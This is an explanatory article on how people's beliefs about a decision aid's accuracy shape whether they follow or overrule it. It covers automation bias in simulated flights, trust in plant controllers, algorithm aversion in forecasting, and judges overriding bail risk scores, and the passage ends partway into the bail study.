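# How beliefs about an AI aid's ability affect the decisions people make with it

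## How a decision aid can help or harm the person using it

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or warning, or that does part of a task under the person's supervision. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot, a program that flags suspicious areas on an X-ray, a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail, and a chatbot that drafts an answer for someone to check. The person using the aid, called the operator, can overrule it. A common reason for keeping an operator is the hope that the operator and the aid together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

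Operators often follow wrong advice from an aid and reject advice that would have prevented a mistake. One possible explanation is that they hold mistaken beliefs. To use an aid well, an operator has to judge how accurate it is, how accurate they are without it, and on which cases each is likely to be right. People can get any of these judgements wrong. But operators also act out of habit, in haste, or because they feel the decision should be theirs, so even someone with a perfectly accurate view of an aid may use it badly.

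### Trust and reliance

Writers on automation long used the word "trust" loosely, to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the act of depending on another party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The paper placed this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot's belief that the autopilot holds altitude well contributes to trust in it. Switching it on is reliance, which is the behaviour of following an aid or handing it the task.

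Trusting an aid, intending to use it and actually using it are only loosely linked. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general and turn down a particular recommendation.

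Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intentions correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A person can rate an aid highly just because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, so the review provides less evidence about professionals.

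### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave much of the later literature its names for the two failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads operators to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. The more common terms today are over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance means following the aid when one's own judgement or a check would have done better, and under-reliance means overruling or ignoring the aid when following it would have done better.

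Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which they attributed to designers forgetting how rare the event is that the alarm should detect. Suppose that a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, and that an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks. A thousand checks then produce about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who thinks any given alarm is probably false is correct, but ignoring it is still a mistake wherever a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary check. So people can under-rely on an aid even when their beliefs about it are accurate. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects the people left working with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

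Lee and See give real-world examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their potential benefit.

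Lee and See recommend that people's trust in an aid match its real capability, which they call calibration. Too much trust (overtrust) can lead people to misuse the aid, and too little (distrust) can lead them to disuse it. General wariness doesn't solve the problem, since in an experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%. Beliefs about the aid's accuracy, which underlie trust, are calibrated if they match its real accuracy, either on average or on each kind of case. The difference is important because a belief that is right on average can still be too high for some kinds of case and too low for others.

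### A worked example

Suppose an operator answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time and an aid does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong than when it is right. There are four kinds of case, depending on whether the operator and the aid are each right or wrong, and multiplying the probabilities gives how often each kind occurs.

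| Who is right | Calculation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Only the aid | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |
| Only the operator | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |

The operator and the aid agree in 62% of cases. Both are right in 56% and both are wrong in 6%, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal these shared errors. They disagree in the other 38%, and because the question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. An operator who always keeps the shared answers can gain or lose from the aid only when the two disagree. If the operator settled every disagreement correctly, they would score 56 + 38 = 94%.

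Now let the operator follow the aid in a fixed share r of the disagreements, with no idea which ones to pick. They collect that share of the 24% in which only the aid is right, and keep the rest of the 14% in which only they are right:

accuracy = 56% + 24% × r + 14% × (1 − r) = 70% + 10% × r

At r = 0 the operator ignores the aid and scores 70%. At r = 0.5 the score is 75%, better than the operator alone but worse than the aid alone. At r = 1 it is 80%, the maximum. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad can therefore at best match the more accurate of the two. This holds even if their errors are not independent. However much the errors overlap, the share of cases in which only the aid is right is ten percentage points larger than the share in which only the operator is right, because that is the difference between 80% and 70%.

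To do better, the operator has to tell good advice from bad. If they accept the aid's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right, and reject it in half of those where it is wrong, the score is 56 + 0.9 × 24 + 0.5 × 14 = 84.6%. Compared with the aid's own 80%, the operator loses 2.4 points by overruling good advice and gains 7 by overruling bad advice, a net gain of 4.6. When a person with an aid does better than either alone, the result is called complementarity. It requires the operator to be right more often than wrong when overruling the aid. This is hard because the aid is right in 63% of disagreements (24 out of 38), and many studies have found that people with an AI do worse than the AI alone.

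The figures of 90% and 50% correspond to two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for measuring how appropriately someone relies on an aid. They ask participants for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. One rate is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to right advice, and the other is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Cases in which the first answer already matches the advice are excluded. Raees and Papangelis show that an older convention uses only the advice and the final answer, so the 6% of shared mistakes count as over-reliance even though the aid changed nobody's mind. Ten of their 22 studies followed the older convention and ten the newer one, so two experiments can report different rates of "over-reliance" for the same behaviour.

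### What a wrong belief costs

A simple rule adds the operator's beliefs to the calculation. The operator compares how accurate they think the aid is with how accurate they think they are, and whenever they disagree with the aid, they side with whichever they rate higher. This is also the best available policy if both estimates are right and the operator has no case-specific information about who is right.

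Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 80% of the time. If they know both figures, they follow the aid and score 80%. If they think the aid is right only 60% of the time, they keep to their own answers and score 70%, which is ten points lower but no worse than before they had the aid. If the aid is in fact right 60% of the time and the operator thinks it is right 80% of the time, they follow it throughout and fall from 70% to 60%. This harm comes entirely from the belief, because with an accurate view of the same aid the operator would have ignored it and stayed at 70%.

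Under this rule, the size of a mistaken belief about the aid matters less than whether it puts the aid's accuracy above or below the person's own. Someone who is right 70% of the time will follow the 80% aid whether they think it is right 71% or 99% of the time. They will ignore the 60% aid if they think it is right 69% of the time, but if they think it is right 71% of the time, they will follow it and their accuracy will fall by ten percentage points. People's beliefs about their own accuracy matter as much as their beliefs about the aid. If the same person thinks they are right 85% of the time, they will reject the 80% aid even though they judge its accuracy correctly.

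Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed that operators do make a comparison of this kind. They expected people to overestimate themselves and, before any experience with an aid, to overestimate the aid too. Their experiments give the idea mixed support. Students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When told they would have an automated aid, they predicted that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, compared with about 46 when told they would have a previous participant's answers. Their initial confidence in the machine was therefore high. In experiments where students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, they chose at the end whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a small payment.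 Among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

The comparison rule predicts the opposite. In one of these experiments, 23% of the students explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which fits an account based on belief. Others wrote that a reward ought to depend on their own performance, which is a view about fairness rather than accuracy. When students see the aid's answer may also matter. In a separate experiment they saw it first, and they erred in 27% of cases when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues read as more misuse than disuse. The results are hard to compare directly because one design recorded judgements slide by slide and the other recorded a single choice at the end. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists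 misjudging the usefulness of the aid or of manual control as only one of three causes of misuse and disuse. Another is failing to notice that there is a choice.

### Knowing which cases the aid gets wrong

An accurate belief about an aid's average ability can determine whether the aid helps or harms the operator's decisions. But for the operator and the aid together to do better than either would alone, the operator also needs to know something about particular cases.

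An operator can benefit from knowing where an aid errs more often, even without detecting individual errors. Suppose the aid, which is right 80% of the time overall, is right on 95% of routine cases and 65% of unusual ones, that the two kinds are equally common, and that the operator is right on 70% of each. An operator who knows only the aid's overall accuracy follows it on every case and scores 80%. One who knows its accuracy on each kind follows it on routine cases, relies on their own judgement on unusual ones, and scores 82.5%.

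Lee and See had already considered calibration alone too coarse, so they added resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. If a driver trusts a car's automation as much in heavy rain as on a clear motorway, that trust has low specificity, even if it matches the automation's average capability.

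Whether a person can gain such knowledge depends on the aid's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could learn, from systematic ones. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the aid if it is better on average and never follow it if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. How much it can help also depends on which cases the operator gets right. In the 70%/80% example, if the operator got wrong every case that the aid got wrong, even perfect discrimination would yield only 80%. If the two never erred on the same case, perfect discrimination would yield 100%.

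Some aids make the sorting easier by attaching a probability to each answer. These predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Even if an aid's predictions are perfectly calibrated, the operator's beliefs about the aid may not be, and the operator can badly misjudge it.

### How much people rely, and how well

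*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into a general framework. It separates the quantity of reliance, which is the share of recommendations a person follows, from its quality, which is how well the person picks the ones to follow. For yes/no decisions, each quantity of reliance allows a range of accuracies. If an aid is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40%, if every overruled recommendation was right, to 100%, if every one was wrong. The framework measures quality by the person's position within this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

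The operator who scored 84.6% follows 90.6% of the aid's recommendations, counting the cases where the two already agreed. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, an operator who follows that share can score anywhere from 70.6% to 89.4%. A score of 84.6% is about three quarters of the way up that range and beats the aid alone. An operator who followed just as many recommendations, but chose at random when to give way in a disagreement, would score 77.5%, which is about seven points lower and worse than the aid alone.

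Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that too much overruling makes complementarity impossible, however skilled the operator. An 80% accurate aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, so someone who overrules 41 of its recommendations must overrule at least 21 correct ones, and will make more errors than the aid alone. In general, if the aid's accuracy is p, the operator must follow more than 2p − 100% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it. This threshold is 60% for an 80% aid and 80% for a 90% aid. There is no similar upper limit, because someone who follows nearly every recommendation can still do slightly better than the aid if their few overrulings are good. Beliefs about average accuracy therefore also matter because an operator who seriously underrates a very good aid may overrule it too often to beat it, however well they spot its errors.

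People can seem to over-rely on an AI even when they would do better by following it every time. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their measures to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right about 67.4% of the time. Participants in one condition followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases. They accepted wrong advice in 28.5% of cases and overruled right advice in 10.0%, so most of their errors look like over-reliance. But they overruled wrong advice in only 4.1% of cases, so they would have done better by always following the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats this sort of contradiction as a flaw in the usual definition of over-reliance, which includes any acceptance of wrong advice.

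Their alternative defines reliance as the probability of following the aid when it and the person disagree, which is r in the worked example. They compare this with the r of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split any lost accuracy into what the person loses by following the aid too often or too seldom and what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the case material in the worked example would allow an ideal decision-maker to reach 94%. The operator who scored 84.6% followed the aid in about 75% of disagreements, whereas the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 63%. Someone who followed it in 75% but chose those cases perfectly would score 89.4%. The operator therefore lost 4.6 points by following the aid too often and 4.8 by following it in the wrong cases, for a total shortfall of 9.4 points. Telling this operator the aid's average accuracy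 might reduce the first loss but would do little to reduce the second.

Accuracy scores alone don't always show how well people choose which recommendations to overrule. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow an aid half the time, at random. The aid is right 70% of the time, and they score 50%. Two different changes to the display could each raise their score to 60%. With the first, people overrule the aid more often and catch every wrong recommendation. With the second, they follow nearly every recommendation, and the few they overrule are all correct. In small samples, people can also beat the aid by luck. If an aid gets seven out of ten cases right, someone who follows seven of its recommendations, picked at random, and overrules the other three has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the aid.

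*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of input. But participants did not overrule wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%), and the difference was well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an aid is right more often than it is wrong, following it more often will produce this kind of gain even if people have learned nothing about its mistakes.

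## Operators in simulated cockpits and process plants

In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers automated more and more of the work of running factories and aircraft. Operators who had once adjusted pumps and valves themselves now watched a machine do it and decided when to step in. Psychologists wanted to know what those decisions depended on, so they built simulated plants in which they could choose when the automation failed and record what the operator did next.

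### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray, at the University of Illinois, used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could leave these on or take over by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version, in which the operator controls an orange juice feed pump, a steam pump and a heater. The aim is to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recirculating it.

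Lee and Moray published their findings in 1992 and 1994. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and Lee compared these ratings with the control mode they used. He introduced both brief and continuous faults, and their effects on trust lasted for several trials. According to Gao and Lee, trust in the 1992 experiment did not fully recover even after the automation controlling a pump became more reliable.

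Self-confidence changed differently in a 2002 experiment by See, in which 24 people ran the later version of the plant. In the condition that Gao and Lee plot, self-confidence fell slightly when faults affected manual control. It rose by a much larger amount when faults in the automation led people to run the plant by hand, presumably because they found that they could do it.

Lee and Moray's main finding was that use of the automation depended on the difference between the two ratings. Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they didn't. They seldom mixed the two within a trial. This is close to the comparison rule in the worked example of the previous section, although the operators were comparing attitudes, and either attitude could be mistaken. (People often overrate their own judgement, as later experiments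 with fact-checkers found.)

Gao and Lee built a computer model of such operators and fitted a curve to the results. If d is trust minus self-confidence, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1, the chance of using automatic control is

100% / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (d + 0.09)))

The simulated operators have a 61% chance of choosing automation when their trust in it equals their self-confidence, because they slightly favour automation. The chance rises to 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to 25% when it is 0.3 lower.

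### Where the rule fails

The difference between trust and self-confidence only partly determined whether operators used automatic or manual control. Operators also tended to stay in the mode they were already using, and some favoured one mode throughout. Lee found that these individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Gao and Lee's model shows how inertia can arise. At each step, trust moves a fraction of the way towards the operator's current belief about the automation's capability. Gao and Lee set that fraction at one half, which fitted Lee and Moray's 1992 data. The operator changes mode only when trust and self-confidence differ by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.27 in either direction.

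Suppose an operator's trust in the automation starts at 1 and their self-confidence stays at 0.6. A fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2, and the operator sees this at once. Trust falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and the operator takes over only at the third step, when trust is far enough below self-confidence. When the fault ends, trust climbs to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.91, and the operator hands control back only at the third step. So even an operator with an accurate belief about the automation's capability can spend two steps in the wrong mode after each change.

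The delay can be much longer if the operator has to be using the automation to see how well it works. Someone who has switched to manual control then cannot learn that the fault is over, so their low opinion of the automation persists. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered only partly in the 1992 experiment, while participants in some other studies went back to the automation without delay.

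Lee's statistical model, which combined trust and self-confidence with individual biases, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. These figures overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence because the model also included the operator's past use of the controllers, which predicts present use well when people rarely switch, whatever they believe.

Trust and reliance are much more weakly related when one person is compared with another. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged correlations between the two across published studies and got 0.15, so differences in trust explained about 2% of the differences in reliance. For Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment she lists correlations between −0.17 and −0.23, meaning that operators who trusted the automation more tended to use it slightly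 less. These results are compatible with each operator switching to manual when trust falls below self-confidence, because two operators with the same trust will behave differently if one is much more self-confident than the other. In Patton's own experiments, where participants managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, use of the automation was again related to the difference between trust and self-confidence.

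Lee also found that operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship in a 1996 study. Checking less saves effort while the automation works, but it makes a failure easier to miss.

### A flight task with faultless gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this harm by giving some people an imperfect aid and others none. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over the eight flights.

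Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. A student who ignored it and watched the gauges and map could have got everything right.

Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong prompt without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. Only one resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. The researchers called this pattern automation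 bias, the tendency to follow an aid in place of, or against, better available evidence.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The bottom right figure, for wrong prompts, was calculated by subtraction from the group's total.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
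| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid's correct prompts led the students to handle about 11 more events correctly, and its failures led them to handle about 6 fewer. But the aid itself handled 88 events correctly, so the students added almost nothing to its performance, even though they had perfect instruments.

Too high an opinion of the aid is unlikely to explain these errors. The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but the students' average estimate for each was about 82%. Even so, they obeyed most of its wrong prompts. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions).

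Beliefs about reliability may still have made some difference. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but she describes the opposite relationship in the text. Even if the table is right, the cause is unclear. Suspicion may have led students to check the gauges, or students who checked may have found more of the aid's mistakes.

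Professional pilots also acted against their stated beliefs. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Yet the same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

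### How reliable an aid has to be

Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100 and still did more good than harm. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. They gathered 20 studies of aids that diagnose or detect such things as faults or targets, and extracted 35 comparisons between people with an aid of known reliability and people without one. They fitted a straight line relating the aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance from using it. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability.

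This threshold is an average over the tasks and people in those studies. As the worked example showed, someone who always follows an aid gains only if it is more accurate than they are, while someone who ignores it loses nothing. The threshold therefore varies with how well people do without the aid and how much they rely on it.

The kind of error an aid makes also matters. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of events when it prompted them correctly, 59% when it stayed silent and 35% when it prompted them wrongly. Students without it scored 84% overall. If these rates held for less reliable aids, students would match the unaided score with an aid that was right about 70% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. If it otherwise gave wrong prompts, it would have to be right about 82% of the time. Students would probably check a less reliable aid more often,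 which would lower both figures.

Wickens and Dixon also found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when workload was high, presumably because busy people have less time to catch its mistakes. For rare events, a single accuracy percentage can be meaningless. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9% accurate but misses every fault.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* places the threshold at around 75%, and notes that people's dependence on an aid may also vary with how obvious its errors are. Below the threshold, people may keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Above the threshold, they tend to do better than they would alone but worse than if they followed the aid completely. Either pattern could result from a mistaken belief about the aid or from the effort of checking.

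### Bainbridge's ironies

Years before these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people were badly suited to supervising automation. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them whatever tasks the designers don't know how to automate. The operator ends up watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

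Bainbridge thought people could neither monitor an automated system well nor check its decisions well. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer takes more into account than a person can, and works faster, the operator cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept.

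Taking over from an automatic system is difficult because skills fade without practice, and an emergency demands more skill than normal running. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator monitoring an automatic system may have only seconds to work out what is happening before taking over.

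Bainbridge's argument implies that an operator's self-confidence can become outdated. Someone who ran a plant well by hand for years may still feel able to do so after a long period of only monitoring it, even though their skill has declined. By the comparison rule, they would then take over when they should leave the automation on. Bainbridge mentions one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because it assures them that they can take over if necessary.

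Later work supported her concern about monitoring but gave a different explanation. Boredom does not easily explain the omission errors in Skitka's experiment, where students had about 100 events to handle in a little over an hour, and those without an aid missed hardly any of the six critical ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

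Bainbridge's remedy was training, and she suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most of it because their operators rarely have to intervene. Skitka tested simple forms of instruction in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Telling students that they must verify the aid's prompts made no reliable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each prompt or adding a second crew member. Explaining omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong prompts they obeyed from 3.8 out of six with the usual training to 2.6, but it did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

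## Forecasters and bail judges who override a more accurate algorithm

Skitka's students mostly followed their aid when it was wrong. Forecasters often err the other way, keeping to their own judgement when a better formula is available. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found that statistical formulas were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. People who override a better formula may have a low opinion of it, but they may also have aims or information that it leaves out, or fear blame for following it.

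### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's percentile rank in their class. A model built from the same kind of data also predicted these ranks.

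The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how the students had actually done. Another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

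The model was better than the participants, but not very good. Its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and theirs by 27. The participants would have done better to ignore the applications and guess the 50th percentile for every student, which would have been off by about 25 on average.

In all four experiments that varied whether people saw the model's forecasts, those who saw them were less likely to bet on the model. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human forecaster's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for the preference for a less accurate human forecaster, and concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm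 faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

The table shows how often participants in the first experiment thought each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth. The bottom row is calculated from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| What the group saw first | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
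| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual accuracy | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model err made people's beliefs about it more accurate. Those who had not seen its forecasts thought it was right more than twice as often as it was. Those who saw only the model's forecasts gave a lower estimate of 28%, which was closer to the truth. But they had no feedback on their own forecasts, and their main remaining mistake was thinking they would be right 33% of the time themselves. Given these beliefs, they should have chosen their own forecasts under the comparison rule, and most people who saw the model perform did.

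The rule doesn't explain the choices of people who saw both. On average they still rated the model higher than themselves, but most bet on their own forecasts. They gave these ratings after betting, but anyone adjusting a rating to justify a bet on themselves would have rated themselves higher. In an experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

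A low opinion of the model explains only part of people's aversion to it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that reduced confidence in the model accounted for some of the effect of seeing it perform, but people with equal confidence in both forecasters usually chose the human. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles instead of five, participants became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer chose it. The aversion also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own work can't fully explain it. In the first experiment, choosing oneself over the model cost only about 40 cents on average, so even a mild preference for one's own forecasts could outweigh the money.

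One such preference may be for having some say in the result. In three further experiments with paid forecasts, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. A small adjustment can do little to correct a bad forecast, so people who accept the algorithm only when they can make one probably did not reject it solely because they thought it inaccurate. Capping the adjustment can also limit the harm from poor judgement. People who can move a forecast by at most two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to its error, whereas participants in the first 2015 experiment added more than four by using their own forecasts.

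### The same advice under two labels

Other experiments found a preference for algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. Lay people followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. They did so when making numerical estimates about an image and when forecasting how popular songs would be or whether people would be attracted to each other.

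The two sets of results are compatible because the designs differ. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human before they saw it perform. Logg mainly compared an algorithm with another person, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between an algorithm and themselves. When Logg and her colleagues offered that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

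The experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to hand over all their forecasts to the algorithm or none. Logg and colleagues measured the weight people gave to advice, which is how far they moved from their first answer towards it. Someone who first estimates 100, gets advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 25%. A person can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's and still give it too little. Giving it too little weight is called automation neglect, and researchers have also found it among radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI.

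Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They may have overestimated their own skill, or discounted the advice out of a habit that had served them well elsewhere.

*In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

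Labels can affect experts differently depending on what the advice is. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with an incorrect proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the right grade. For some teachers it was 8, making the proposed grade too harsh, and for others it was 2, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to an AI or a human colleague, then asked each teacher for their own grade.

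A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers were 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and his colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. With the lenient grade, teachers were off by an average of 1.8 points under the AI label and 1.9 under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

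These teachers over-relied on the AI's harsh grade more than on a colleague's. It is unclear whether they did so because they thought highly of the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the grading may have influenced the ratings. At the end of the survey, teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Three quarters of those who wrote about their reservations raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI would allow for a child's illness or family circumstances. A teacher with such concerns might reject an AI's grade while accepting that it had marked the answers correctly.

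### Judging the judges' overrides

Bail decisions show what happens when professionals can overrule an algorithm in real cases. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free before trial and on what conditions. One possible condition is cash bail, money the defendant must deposit to be released. Many courts give judges a risk score, which uses facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. A rule turns the score into a recommendation, which the judge may override.

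In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

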